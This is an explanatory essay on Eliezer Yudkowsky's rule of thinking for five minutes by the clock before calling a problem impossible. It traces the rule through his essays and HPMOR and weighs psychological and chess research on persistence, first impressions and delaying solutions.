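# Thinking for five minutes by the clock: Yudkowsky's rule against giving up too soon

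## What the rule says and where it comes from

The five-minute rule is advice from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who also writes about human reasoning. He tells people not to call a problem impossible, or say that no better option exists, until they have thought about it for five minutes by a real clock. Readers know the rule mainly from LessWrong, the online forum on reasoning that he founded, and from his Harry Potter fan fiction. There seem to be no experiments on the rule itself, but psychologists have studied related questions, such as how soon people give up on a hard task and how deadlines affect their thinking.

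The fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), ran as a serial on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015 and came to 122 chapters. In this version, Harry grew up with an Oxford professor who taught him science at home, and Yudkowsky uses the plot to explain ideas from cognitive science and philosophy. The rule appears in *Chapter 25*, when Harry, aged eleven, wants to discredit Rita Skeeter, a newspaper reporter who has been asking questions about him. He recruits Fred and George Weasley, twin brothers and the best pranksters in the school, to invent a false story about him and get Skeeter and her editors to print it. The story must be as ridiculous as possible while still getting into the paper, and proof that it was false must come out afterwards.

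Harry also tells the twins he would rather hear that they have nothing than receive something mediocre. Almost at once, George says he can't think of anything, and Fred agrees and apologises.

Harry tells the twins that thinking of things can take longer than two seconds. He says nobody should call a question impossible before having "taken an actual clock and thought about it for five minutes", while watching the minute hand. He adds, "Not five minutes metaphorically, five minutes by a physical clock." He then gives a separate instruction, which he credits to the psychologist Norman Maier, to discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing any solution.

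The twins say only that they haven't thought of an idea, never that the problem is "impossible", but Harry answers as though they had said no idea existed. His reading is fair, because people who say "I can't think of anything" after two seconds have usually given up just as firmly as those who say "it can't be done". The rule therefore covers more remarks than its literal wording suggests.

Yudkowsky first posted this chapter between the end of April and the middle of July 2010, although the copy on LessWrong is dated March 2015. The 2010 range is based on his author's note to chapter 18, which marks two months of the serial, and on readers' discussion of chapter 31, which was already under way on 16 July. He says on HPMOR's website that he may have edited chapters after posting them, so the 2010 wording may have differed a little from today's.

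### Santa Claus and the blink

The earliest known version of the rule is three years older and much less friendly in tone. In the essay *The Third Alternative* (6 May 2007), Yudkowsky aimed it at people who defend a doubtful policy by saying they looked for something better and found nothing.

His example is Santa Claus. A defender of the custom might argue that belief in Santa gives children a sense of wonder and makes them behave well in the hope of presents, and that both benefits would be lost without it. On this view, the belief is a "Noble Lie", a falsehood worth keeping for the good it does.

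Yudkowsky grants all the premises for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. The defender has compared Santa only with doing nothing, and a policy can be better than doing nothing without being the best one available. Parents who want to give their children a sense of wonder could take them to watch a Space Shuttle launch or give them science fiction novels. Parents who want good behaviour could try praise instead of bribes. These are the "third alternatives" of the title, and they make the defender's choice between Santa and nothing a false dilemma.

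Some false dilemmas are honest mistakes, because good options can be hard to see. Yudkowsky objects to the ones that arise when a person wants to justify a policy and so has no reason to look for a better one, which would destroy the justification. He points out that every search has to stop somewhere, since nobody buying a house can inspect every house in the city. But he suspects that people keep searching when they find a policy that would help others but disadvantage themselves, and stop as soon as they find a convenient one with some defensible benefit. He later named this habit motivated stopping.

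Yudkowsky introduces the clock in a question for such a person to ask: "Did I spend five minutes with my eyes closed, brainstorming wild and creative options"? The time has to be measured by a clock because otherwise, he writes, people blink. They shut their eyes, open them again, and report that they searched for alternatives but there weren't any. The blink is dangerous because the report can be sincere, since something that felt like a search did take place. Someone who wants the search to be over is a poor judge of how long it lasted, and a clock's reading doesn't depend on what that person wants. Yudkowsky only recommends a physical clock here, but three years later Harry makes it a condition.

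Yudkowsky saw that a person could rig the search by spending the full five minutes producing only obviously bad options. In *The Third Alternative*, he follows the question about the five minutes by asking whether the searcher was careful not to think of a good option. Earlier in the essay, he tests motive by asking whether you would be glad to discover a better alternative or would feel a tiny flash of reluctance before letting the old policy go. The 2007 version therefore combines a timed search with some self-examination, and other people could check only the timing.

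Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was one of the first readers to comment. He wrote that he had tried for five minutes to invent a better noble lie than Santa Claus and had failed, because Santa serves a whole package of goals remarkably well. Yudkowsky replied that the main use of Santa was to give children practice in doubting what adults tell them, and that the custom was easy to improve by that standard. He suggested that parents announce in a stern voice that Santa rewards only those who believe in him as hard as they can, and drop the part about being good.

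This is funny, but it does not quite answer Hanson's point, since Hanson was judging Santa as a whole and Yudkowsky substituted a single purpose he chose himself. It does suggest that Hanson may not have used his five minutes to ask again what Santa was for. Hanson still followed the rule. He searched before saying that he had found nothing, and other people can continue from where he stopped.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, objected to the example because a child could have shuttle launches, novels and Santa together. Yudkowsky replied that there are exponentially many ways to give a child wonder but a parent's time is limited, so the options compete even if the parent picks the best five. This seems weak against Santa, who takes up very little of a parent's time. His better reply was that the Santa custom has bribery built into it, and an option without that drawback would tend to replace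 it rather than be added to it. The objection doesn't undermine the rule, because Sotala had noticed that the options could be combined, which is the sort of thing five minutes of looking ought to turn up.

A commenter called Rob Spear raised a deeper difficulty. He asked how anyone who invented an alternative to a custom like Santa could prove that it was better, since the effects of such customs are hard to trace. The rule doesn't help with this, because five minutes of brainstorming can produce more candidates but someone still has to compare them.

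### Luke Skywalker's five minutes

Yudkowsky's *Use the Try Harder, Luke* (2008), posted on 2 October, also mentions five minutes. The day before, he had published *Trying to Try* (2008), which is about effort. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, people who only try to try put in "much less work" than people who try.

The new post is about a scene in *The Empire Strikes Back*. Luke Skywalker's spaceship has sunk in a swamp, and his teacher Yoda tells him to raise it with the Force, a power that moves objects with the mind. The ship begins to rise, then sinks again. Luke says it is too big, complains that Yoda wants the impossible, and walks away. Yudkowsky presents what he calls a little-known outtake, in which Mark Hamill, the actor who played Luke, argues with George Lucas about the script.

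The outtake is fiction, and Yudkowsky made up both sides of the argument. He introduced it as if it were real, and at least one reader believed it. A regular commenter who signed as "retired urologist" wondered why George Lucas should count as an authority on anything. When someone asked whether he had taken the conversation for a real one, he admitted the misunderstanding.

Hamill, as Yudkowsky writes him, cannot see how Luke concluded "impossible" without proving anything. The ship had already started to move, which Hamill calls the feasibility demonstration, and Yoda, with eight hundred years in the field, has just told Luke that it should be doable. Luke also can't just quit, because without the ship he will spend the rest of his life in a swamp. Hamill asks for a scene in which Luke is still trying a month later, and Lucas refuses. Hamill then suggests showing a sunset and a sunrise,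 with Luke straining all night before he gives up, and Lucas refuses again. Finally, Hamill begs for five minutes. Lucas won't stop the film for five minutes while a spaceship bobs in a swamp. He says that no one in the audience will notice anything odd, since people would not try for five minutes even "if the fate of humanity were at stake".

The post criticizes a different fault from the one in the 2007 Santa essay. Luke lacks effort. The earlier diagnosis, that he secretly hopes his search will fail, fits him poorly, because he badly needs the ship and isn't protecting a comfortable policy (though the post opens with a line from the computer scientist John McCarthy about the "will to fail"). The dialogue doesn't mention a clock. Hamill comes down from a month to five minutes because that is the smallest amount of trying he can ask for without embarrassment, and the joke depends on Luke's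 not managing even that.

One commenter found the piece funny but argued that Luke's persistence makes sense only if he believes Yoda. If Luke had waded in and tried to lift the ship with his arms, the buoyant, air-filled cockpit might have risen a little, but he would soon have concluded, correctly, that he could not lift the rest and might seriously injure his back trying. Even if the best weightlifting coach in the galaxy had told him the lift was feasible, Luke could reasonably have thought that this was easy for the coach to say and declined to try again without much more training.

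The objection is a good one against trying for a month. It also weakens Hamill's argument from the first wobble of the ship, since a small early success can come from something, here buoyancy, that won't be enough to finish the job. It has much less force against trying for five minutes. How much Luke needs to trust Yoda depends on how much effort another attempt takes and what success would be worth. A month of straining in a swamp is a lot of effort, so he would want good grounds for believing Yoda first. Five more minutes takes almost no effort, and success would get him off the planet, so even a faint chance that Yoda is right is enough. The same holds for five minutes of thinking, which also carries no risk of injury. The commenter has found the rule's limit. The rule gives people a reason to begin, but it doesn't provide the evidence that the task can be done, which they need to decide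 whether to carry on for weeks.

Another reader replied with a fable about two aliens. Phlix plans to reach the stars with a machine that gains ten per cent in speed every second. Claz suggests first working out a theory of motion and energy to see whether such a machine can exist, but Phlix refuses because that would mean admitting the possibility of defeat. The fable is a fair warning about stubbornness, and the dialogue does give grounds for it. The warning doesn't apply to Harry's version of the rule, because he allows people to call a thing impossible and asks only that they think first, and working on Claz's theory would be a sensible way to do that.

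### Two seconds, five minutes, a week

In 2010 Yudkowsky applies the rule to a different mistake. Fred and George have no convenient policy to defend, and after a little more talk they are ready to put real work into the prank. But they judge the problem too soon, treating their lack of ideas so far as a fact about the problem. Yudkowsky has thus used the same five minutes against dishonest searching in 2007, weak effort in 2008 and snap verdicts in 2010. These versions differ in emphasis and overlap. Yudkowsky ends the Santa essay by remarking that people take the earliest excuse to give up when success would be uncomfortable, and Luke, too, says "impossible" long before he has tried hard enough to justify it. Still, the differences matter when judging whether the rule works. Evidence that people quit too early on puzzles they would like to solve is relevant to the twins, but it has little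 bearing on the parent who would rather not find a substitute for Santa.

Harry's rule sets five minutes as the minimum time someone must think before calling a question impossible. Thinking that long does not by itself justify calling it impossible, and Harry plainly doesn't expect it to guarantee an answer. He tells the twins that he does not want to hear about any failure to think of something for at least a week, and mentions that some people have spent decades trying to think of things. Earlier in the same chapter of HPMOR, he is at breakfast working on the question of where magic comes from when he realizes he may still be working on it at thirty. He remembers a story from the early days of artificial intelligence about a professor who assigned the whole problem of computer vision to one graduate student, and feels some sympathy for the student.

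The twins make progress once Harry has gone. Before starting on his job, they effortlessly invent rumours about one of their teachers. When they turn to the assignment, Fred nearly repeats the original mistake. Skeeter has to believe the story and everyone else has to laugh at it, and he says, "We can't do both things at the same time." This time they keep talking, though neither of them looks at a clock. George says they will need false evidence good enough to convince her. Fred doubts that they can make it by themselves, and George points at the large pile of money Harry has left them, which they can use to hire people who can. In a later scene they are in the cellar of a sweetshop at three in the morning, asking its owner for help. None of this is evidence that the rule works, since Yudkowsky decides what the twins think of and when.

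Yudkowsky does not explain in any of the three pieces why the minimum should be five minutes rather than two or twenty. He seems to have chosen five because it is short enough that nobody can plead a lack of time. At least one follower has since dropped the figure. *Thinking By The Clock*, a later LessWrong post, quotes Harry's remark about the two seconds and describes it as the first lesson from the site that its writer deliberately practised. The writer used to call the technique "Thinking For Five Minutes" but now considers that name a misnomer, because the thinking sometimes takes much less time.

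## A minimum time before giving up

People usually stop looking for a solution when they feel they have looked hard enough. Someone who follows the five-minute rule ignores that feeling until five minutes have passed on a clock. They set this minimum before they start, when they don't yet know how bored they will get or how much they will like their first answer. The rule is worth following only if the feeling of having looked hard enough is unreliable.

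Yudkowsky developed his reason for distrusting it in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, an essay from October 2007. He starts from a distinction he credits to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people dislike a conclusion, they ask whether the evidence compels them to accept it, and when they like one, they ask only whether the evidence allows them to. Yudkowsky suggests that the same bias affects how long people search. Motivated stopping is the habit he had described in the Santa essay. The opposite error is motivated continuation, in which someone who secretly dislikes the best option so far keeps looking for another.

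His example of continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher argued that some people might carry a gene that made them likely both to smoke and to get the disease. He smoked and worked as a consultant for tobacco firms, so Yudkowsky suspects he had a hidden motive for wanting more evidence. Such delay is hard to criticise because it looks like scientific caution. Yudkowsky replies that gathering evidence takes money and time, and that people can act on what they have and change their minds later.

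He tells the two errors apart mainly by how hard the missing evidence is to get. Stopping is suspicious when the conclusion is comfortable and quick, easy checks remain, such as looking at a website or closing your eyes for "five minutes by the clock" to think of a better option. Continuing is suspicious when the evidence is unwelcome and more evidence would be hard to get and slow to arrive.

Five minutes of thought takes less time than almost any other way of getting evidence, so the rule can't cause much needless delay by itself. But it sets only a minimum, so a person who dislikes the answer can always start another five minutes. One commenter on the essay described a stricter practice for tests of psychic powers, in which the tester calculates the number of trials beforehand and runs exactly that many. Otherwise, the tester could wait for a lucky streak and stop there. Fixing the number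 keeps testers from continuing too long or stopping too soon, while the five-minute rule addresses only the second error.

### What five minutes can buy

Suppose someone is about to do a tedious job by hand and wonders whether there is a quicker way. They think there is a 20% chance that a findable solution exists. If it does, five minutes of honest thought has a 50% chance of finding it. The search therefore has a 10% chance of success, so it is worth spending the five minutes if the solution would save more than 50.

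The same numbers determine how much a failed search should change this person's mind. Out of 100 such problems, 20 have a findable solution, and the search finds 10 of them. Of the 90 problems where it fails, 10 still have a solution. So after an honest search fails, the chance that a solution exists drops from 20% to about 11%, which is still far too high to call the problem impossible.

A half-hearted search might find an existing solution only 5% of the time. In 100 problems, it would find one solution and fail on 99, of which 19 have a solution. Failure would therefore lower the chance that a solution exists only from 20% to about 19%. People who blink and report that they searched treat their failure as evidence, when it is hardly any evidence at all. A five-minute minimum prevents only the shortest of these searches.

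The example can be extended by assuming that each new five minutes also has a 50% chance of finding a solution, if there is one. After one failure, another five minutes succeeds about 5.6% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if a solution would save more than 90 minutes. After two failures, a solution would have to save more than 170 minutes. The case for continuing weakens with each failure, but it stays strong for quite a while on a problem that could take up a week of somebody's time.

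The case for the rule depends on guesses about how likely a solution is and how much extra time helps to find it. If people's first impressions of a problem were accurate, someone who thought it hopeless would usually be right to skip the five minutes. If extra time rarely produced anything, the rule would waste time even on problems that have solutions.

### Does it look impossible?

Lauterman and Ackerman (2019), in *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, studied first impressions using Raven's matrices, puzzles in which eight figures sit in a three-by-three grid and the solver must work out which figure belongs in the empty corner. The researchers made some matrices unsolvable by rearranging the figures to break the pattern. Each student saw fifteen solvable and fifteen unsolvable matrices, for up to four seconds each, and said whether each one could be solved. The students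 then worked on all thirty without a time limit.

They tended to call a matrix unsolvable if the original version was hard, whether or not the version they saw had a solution. They also spent longer on the matrices they had first judged solvable. Fred and George make much the same mistake. Given these results, a minimum time looks useful.

The follow-up, *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), weakens the case. Its first experiment used the same matrices and covered 95 students, including 36 from the earlier study. Students who first judged a matrix solvable again spent longer on it, but only when it had no solution. On the solvable matrices, where giving up early could mean missing a solution, first impressions did not predict how long students worked. Students who first thought a matrix unsolvable were still more likely to give that as their final answer. So first impressions may do harm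 by biasing the final answer, and in that case a longer search would not necessarily correct it.

The second experiment used word puzzles in which the solver sees three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them, here "apple". Ninety students first judged thirty of these puzzles, taking two seconds for each. These first impressions predicted neither how long the students then spent on a puzzle nor their final verdict on it. The result matters because looking for a loose connection between words is more like inventing a prank than completing a pattern is.

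First impressions were better than chance in both experiments, so a snap judgment of "impossible" carries a little information. They were also easily swayed. Half of the puzzles had a solution, but the researchers told some students that only a third did, and these students were more likely to say "unsolvable". *Training improves discrimination of judgements of solvability* reports that practice made people better at spotting which anagrams had a solution, but did not make their judgments better at predicting whether they would later succeed.

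These are all studies of when people choose to stop. Nobody made the students keep working for a set time, so the results can show that a first impression is unreliable, but not that a minimum time would have helped them solve the puzzles they abandoned.

### When the ideas seem to run out

The best evidence for a minimum time comes from *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015). In the first of its seven studies, 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at Thanksgiving dinner, and came up with about 22 ideas each. They predicted they would think of about 10 more in another ten minutes, but they thought of about 15. Outside raters also found the later ideas slightly more original, scoring them 1.88 on average on a three-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the earlier ones.

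The students were right that they would slow down, but they slowed less than they expected. Lucas and Nordgren found the same error with shorter periods. In one study, 99 people spent two minutes listing creative foods or drinks that use peanut butter. They predicted 2.5 more ideas for the next two minutes and produced 4.3. In another, 45 performers from a sketch comedy festival spent four minutes writing endings for a scene. They predicted 5.3 more endings for the next four minutes and produced 6.1, a smaller underestimate. Years of experience made no clear difference to the size of the error.

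One possible explanation is that making a prediction gave people a target to beat. Lucas and Nordgren checked this by having about half of 101 people skip the prediction. Both groups produced nearly the same number of ideas in the extra time.

Whether people underestimate what they would find by continuing depends on the kind of problem. In a study of 149 people, those who worked on word puzzles like the "apple" one predicted 6.3 more solutions in a second four minutes and found 8.7. Those who worked on arithmetic story problems predicted 5.4 and found 5.1. Lucas and Nordgren think creative work misleads people because it feels difficult even when it is going well. They cite an older experiment by Metcalfe and Wiebe in which people solving maths problems could tell when they were getting close, while people solving insight puzzles had little idea until just before the answer came. A clock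 is more useful for insight puzzles, because people are so bad at judging their own progress on them.

The word puzzles come closest to the twins' situation, since each has an answer that the solver either finds or doesn't. But people had fifty puzzles on the screen and could take them in any order. They had solved only about ten after the first four minutes and may have barely looked at many of the rest, so the later successes don't show that people solved puzzles they had given up on.

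In Lucas and Nordgren's last study, participants spent four minutes thinking of ways for a cancer charity to raise money, earning two cents an idea. They could then pay a fee, one cent for some and six for others, to continue for another four minutes, or spend that time on a different task that paid no bonus. The researchers told them that earlier participants had averaged five more ideas, worth ten cents. Of the 91 participants, 46% chose to switch, including 30% of those with the one-cent fee.

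The people who switched earned 17 cents on average, and those who paid to continue earned 37 after the fee. This comparison is not quite fair, because people who are good at the task have more reason to continue. A separate group of 49 people, who had to continue and paid no fee, earned 30 cents, and they are the closest this research comes to people under a minimum time. The people who switched had produced eight or nine ideas in four minutes, compared with the separate group's fifteen in eight, so they don't seem to have run out of ideas. Those who found the first period harder were more likely to switch, even after the researchers allowed for how many ideas they had produced.

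Quitting didn't save anyone time in this study, since the other task also lasted four minutes. In ordinary life, a person who gives up can do something better with the time, and some people who stop early are right to. The sums were also tiny, and someone might plausibly forgo a few cents to escape a dull task.

Lucas and Nordgren followed up with eight more studies in *The creative cliff illusion* (2020). In one, 165 people who had worked in the charity sector predicted how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute brainstorming task. Across the studies, people expected their creativity to drop as a session went on (the "cliff"), but the quality of their ideas held steady or improved. *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* (2026) suggests that people probably expect the drop because they notice ideas coming more slowly and take this to mean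 that the ideas are getting worse.

The pattern may not hold for every kind of creative work. *Time Course of Creativity in Dance* found that dancers produced more of their good ideas early in a session, and about two-thirds of those early ideas reached the day's final performance. The dancers kept a higher share of their later ideas but had far fewer of them. This is a reason not to expect too much from a long session, but it hardly weakens the case for five minutes, because someone who quits after two seconds also misses the productive early part.

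A larger gap is that none of these people had a reason to want their ideas to run out. Lucas and Nordgren paid them for ideas or entered them in prize draws. They honestly misjudged how much they had left, so the results support using the rule on people like the twins but provide little evidence about motivated stopping.

### First moves and second thoughts in chess

Chess players always have a legal move available, so they are never quite without ideas. But researchers can score each move with a computer, so they can test whether players choose better moves after more thought. In an experiment that Moxley and colleagues published in 2012, players had five minutes to think about each position. On complex positions, players at every level tended to find a better move than the first one they had proposed.

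Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, also used a five-minute schedule. They recruited 92 players through the German Chess Association and showed them four positions. Players had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to work out the consequences and make a final choice. The players stuck with their first move only 37% of the time.

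The players' moves averaged 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, on a scale where the best move scored 5. The gain was larger in tactical positions, where a player has to calculate concrete threats (from 2.22 to 3.11). The computer's scores rose too. Raab and colleagues report no significant effects when they analysed the differences between the quick and slow moves, so the gain is uncertain. They conclude that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones, but these figures are a poor basis for telling club players to trust their first thought.

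Strong players may gain less from extra time. The experiment replicated a study by Medvegy and colleagues, who tested 34 players in 2022 and found that time pressure did not lower the quality of the best players' moves, while weaker players did better with more time. For the rule, this means an expert's quick verdict on a familiar kind of problem deserves more trust than a beginner's. The twins are experts at pranks, but planting a newspaper story is new to them.

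One large study seems to point the other way. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often memorise, and used a chess program to identify the best move in every position. Each extra minute of thought went with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move, even after they allowed for the complexity of the position, the gap between the two best moves and the time left on the player's clock. The version that appeared in May 2026, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, reports the same pattern.

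The players decided for themselves when to stop, so this result doesn't show that thinking makes moves worse. A player who sees a strong move plays it quickly, and one who sees nothing convincing keeps thinking, so long thinks tend to come in positions that the player finds hard. A computer's measure of complexity can only partly correct for that. Sunde and colleagues write that more thought brings more information, which should improve the choice, but that players stop early when the signals are clear, which makes the quick moves look good.

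They also found that, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock chose better. The effect was small, about 0.06 percentage points for each remaining minute. They suggest that players with more time feel less stress. If so, a person who has set aside five minutes might think better than one who is impatient to finish, though this extrapolates a long way from professional chess.

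Sunde and colleagues go further and suggest that longer thought doesn't help in complex positions. Their evidence is shaky, because the relevant results reversed when they measured how much worse a move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best. Another 2026 study of elite players, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, concludes that skill in deliberation is very much part of top-level chess, and that the best players are good at deciding where to spend their time. A fixed minimum for every move would be a bad idea for them. The five-minute rule is much less demanding, since it applies only when someone is about to say that there is no answer.

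### Why five?

None of these researchers compared five minutes with other lengths to see which worked best. Moxley's and Raab's players had five minutes because the experiments were set up that way. Lucas and Nordgren found that people who had already worked for two, four or ten minutes underestimated what they could do in a second period of the same length. If anything, this supports continuing after the first five minutes. Kellogg Insight (2016), a magazine from Nordgren's business school, noted that it was unclear whether Lucas and Nordgren's results applied to work lasting hours, days or weeks.

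In the same article, Nordgren gives a different test for when to stop, which is whether the solutions found so far are good enough. This is sensible for a meeting that has produced only mediocre ideas, and it is close to what Harry tells the twins about preferring nothing to something mediocre. It is less useful for someone looking for an excuse to be satisfied, because that person decides what is good enough. A fixed time is a cruder test, but one that such a person would find harder to argue with.

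The invented example suggests that the right minimum depends on the stakes. Five minutes is too long to spend on a problem worth ten minutes, unless a solution is quite likely, and very little to spend before abandoning a year's work. But a single minimum for every problem is easy to remember, and people can't reduce it to two seconds when they want to stop.

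## How the five minutes are used

People who think about a problem for five minutes may spend all of that time defending their first idea. Harry therefore also tells the twins to discuss every aspect of the problem and collect anything that might be remotely relevant before they look for a solution. If something awesome occurs to them by chance before then, they can write it down and go back to thinking.

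The instruction comes from *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, an essay Yudkowsky posted in October 2007, and the chapter of HPMOR has the same title. The essay opens with a passage about Norman Maier, who studied group problem solving at the University of Michigan, from a 1988 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes writes that groups tend to propose solutions as soon as they start talking. The discussion then turns to the merits of those proposals, people become attached to their own, and nobody suggests anything better. Maier tried to prevent this with an edict: "Do not propose solutions until the problem has been discussed as thoroughly as possible".

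### Three workers and three jobs

Maier demonstrated the edict with a role-play. Three people play assembly-line workers who rotate among three jobs of differing difficulty, and a fourth plays their foreman. The most able worker is also the most dominant, and he wants to rotate because he hates being bored. The least able worker knows that the other two are better at the harder jobs, and he rotates only because the most able worker wants to. An efficiency expert has calculated that output would rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and the most able worker always did the hardest job and the least able the easiest. The group has to discuss this recommendation.

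Maier gave the edict to only some of the groups. Those without it immediately began arguing about whether productivity mattered more than the workers' autonomy and avoiding boredom. Groups with the edict were much more likely to find a compromise, in which the least able worker keeps the easiest job and the other two take turns at the harder ones. This arrangement raises output by 19%.

If the line used to make 100 units a day, it would make 120 under the expert's plan and 119 under the compromise. So almost all the lost output comes from including the least able worker in the rotation, and he never wanted to be in it. A group can discover both facts by asking what each worker wants and where output is lost. A group that starts from the expert's plan is more likely to argue for or against it, which is the kind of false dilemma Yudkowsky complained about in the Santa essay.

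The role-play suits the edict very well, because the description of the workers contains a good compromise for the group to find. Many real problems don't have a good compromise. Dawes also doesn't mention how many groups took part or how often they found the compromise, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

When Harry tells the twins about the experiment, he gets the percentages and the result right, but he calls the workers "junior" and "senior" instead of least and most able, and he leaves out the foreman.

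The foreman may be important. The exercise looks like one that Maier first published in 1952 as "The Change of Work Procedure", which has three assemblers, a supervisor and the same worry about boredom. Stratton (1992), in *An Effective Role-Playing Exercise for Teaching Requisite TQM Supervisory Attitudes/Behaviors*, explains that Maier originally used it to explore how a manager's approach affects workers' resistance to a change. Supervisors who arrive with a solution tend to resist objections and end up bargaining for compliance, while those who present the figures as a problem usually get cooperation and a better solution. Stratton describes a training exercise and gives no counts, but his account suggests that the edict might also work by stopping the boss from selling the expert's plan, which isn't a problem for a person thinking alone.

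Dawes adds that he often used the edict with groups he led, particularly on very tough problems, because people are most likely to propose solutions immediately when a problem is tough. He offers no evidence for that claim about tough problems. He also admits that he had "no objective criterion" for judging how well his groups solved their problems, and says only that the edict appeared to help. Harry repeats the claim to the twins without the caveat.

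Yudkowsky emphatically agrees with Dawes. He writes that most people he meets settle the question of how to build an AI that is good for the world within fifteen seconds. A reader who worked in AI replied that they couldn't think of anyone who was sure how to build general intelligence. Yudkowsky explained that he mostly meant people outside the field, such as a random person in Silicon Valley. Outsiders may answer quickly because they don't know what makes the question hard, so his examples don't show that people rush more when they can see that a problem is difficult.

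### Why groups settle early

Maier's account of his research is more cautious than Harry's. In *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967), Maier reports that groups reach better solutions, and accept them more readily, when the leader separates the stages of the discussion and delays the search for a solution. He cites a 1962 study he published with Allen Solem, *Improving solutions by turning choice situations into problems*. The title describes well what the successful role-play groups did. But the review gives no success rates, and since the leader does two things at once, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the delay.

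The review helps explain why an early proposal can do damage. Maier and his colleague L. R. Hoffman scored each solution proposed in small leaderless groups by subtracting the number of unfavourable comments from the number of favourable ones. The first solution to reach a score of 15 won about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality, and better solutions that came up later got little consideration. The score doesn't measure how many people support a solution, because a few talkative members can raise it by themselves. The edict gives people time to understand the problem before anyone proposes a solution.

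In a 1960 experiment that Maier also ran with Hoffman, untrained leaders got their groups to agree on a solution and then had to ask for a second one. The second tended to be better. Maier thinks this was because the dominant person had won the first argument and stopped dominating. If so, the result is little evidence about people who think alone. But the groups had also discussed the problem for longer and probably understood it better. A person working alone could get that benefit by looking for a second answer after finding the first.

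The experiment also suggests that an early solution does little harm if the group keeps looking, which supports Harry's exception for awesome ideas. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had taken a three-day course in TRIZ, a problem-solving technique, which similarly recommended writing early solutions down, using them to examine the problem further, and carrying on. People who try to push an idea out of their heads may end up thinking about little else, so writing it down seems the more practical version of the edict. The twins don't follow the edict strictly either. When Fred asks whether George's suggestion to fake some evidence was a solution, George says maybe, but that they shouldn't be too strict about it.

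### Thinking alone

Maier notes that individuals get into ruts, and that people in a group can knock each other out of them because their ruts are different. One researcher might try to stop a disease by making people immune to the germ, another by destroying whatever carries it, and a third by changing the environment so that the germ dies before it reaches anyone. Someone working alone has to think of all three. Maier recommends separating the goal from the obstacles and treating each solution as a way to overcome a particular obstacle. One person can do this on paper in five minutes, and the list of obstacles gives them several places to start.

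Yudkowsky also has an argument for delay that doesn't depend on groups. In a study he cites, 24 people predicted which of two options they would later choose, and on average they gave the option they thought likelier a 66% chance. At that rate, about eight would have chosen the other option, but only one did. Yudkowsky concludes that once you can guess what your answer will be, you have probably already decided. Someone who can guess it half a second after hearing the question has had only half a second to be intelligent, and Yudkowsky thinks even half a minute would be an improvement.

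If he is right, five minutes of thinking does little for someone who settled on an answer in the first second. But the sample was only 24 people, and some of them may have had good reasons for their choices that they underrated when they made their predictions. The result shows that people changed their minds less than they expected to, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen better if they had waited.

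*Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition* (Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon, 2003) offers a little more direct evidence. It found that, on problems with no clear right answer, people produced more solutions, and more effective ones, when they saw two conflicting objectives one after the other. The twins' assignment also has two conflicting objectives, since Skeeter has to believe the story and everyone else has to laugh at it. Skeeter has to believe it first, so the twins can work on the two goals separately.

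*Microfoundations of Problem Solving* reports experiments in which directing people's attention to how they framed a problem led them to think more about restructuring it. Directing their attention to implementation led them to think more about the consequences of a solution. So an instruction like Harry's can probably change what people think about, though this doesn't establish that they reach better solutions.

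### Five minutes of planning

One experiment happens to test five minutes of planning. Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974), in *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, put 144 Yale students into groups of four and gave each group 35 minutes to assemble electrical components. Each type of component had a price, and the groups aimed to produce as much value as possible. A third of the groups had to spend the first five minutes planning how to work, with some guidance on what planning might involve. The experimenter told another third not to "waste time" on preliminary discussion, and gave the rest no special instructions.

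The task also had two versions. In one, every member had the same list of components to make, so they could work separately without losing much. In the other, each member's list left out one of the four types and the quantities differed, so the group needed to share information to do well. Members could easily miss this need because each had their own list, tools and work area.

Planning helped when the information was split between members, but when everyone had the same information, groups did better if they were told to skip the discussion. Hackman and colleagues had expected planning to be more useful when information was split, because the obvious way of working on that task was misleading. When the obvious way is fine, planning only uses up time, in this case a seventh of the session.

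The groups with no special instructions did worst on both versions. This is odd, because they didn't discuss strategy and so behaved much like the groups told to skip it. Perhaps a clear instruction of any kind made people work harder. If so, comparing the planners with the uninstructed groups makes planning look more useful than it was. The experiment was also small, with only six groups for each combination of task and instruction.

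Planning how to divide up work is not quite the same as exploring a problem, and none of these students was about to call anything impossible. Still, the result suggests that Harry's second instruction is likely to be worth the time for someone who is ready to give up. They have usually tried the obvious approach and got nowhere, so they have less to lose by spending a few minutes checking whether they have understood the problem. If they already have a good method, they should probably just use it.

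Groups rarely discuss strategy unprompted. Hackman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hackman and Morris in which 100 transcripts from three-person groups contained only 143 comments about strategy, and 36 of the transcripts had none. Groups that made more of these comments tended to produce more creative work, but that may be because more creative groups are more inclined to talk about strategy.

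### Trying in order to have tried

A person could follow both of Harry's instructions and still not really be trying. Yudkowsky raised this objection to his own rule in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, an October 2008 essay. His example is AI researchers who tell him that "Friendly AI", his name for AI that has a positive impact on the world, is impossible. He is pretty sure they have not tried at all. But he thinks that even if they knew the rule and tried for five minutes by the clock, they would come up with nothing, because their aim would be "to have tried to solve it, to make themselves defensible".

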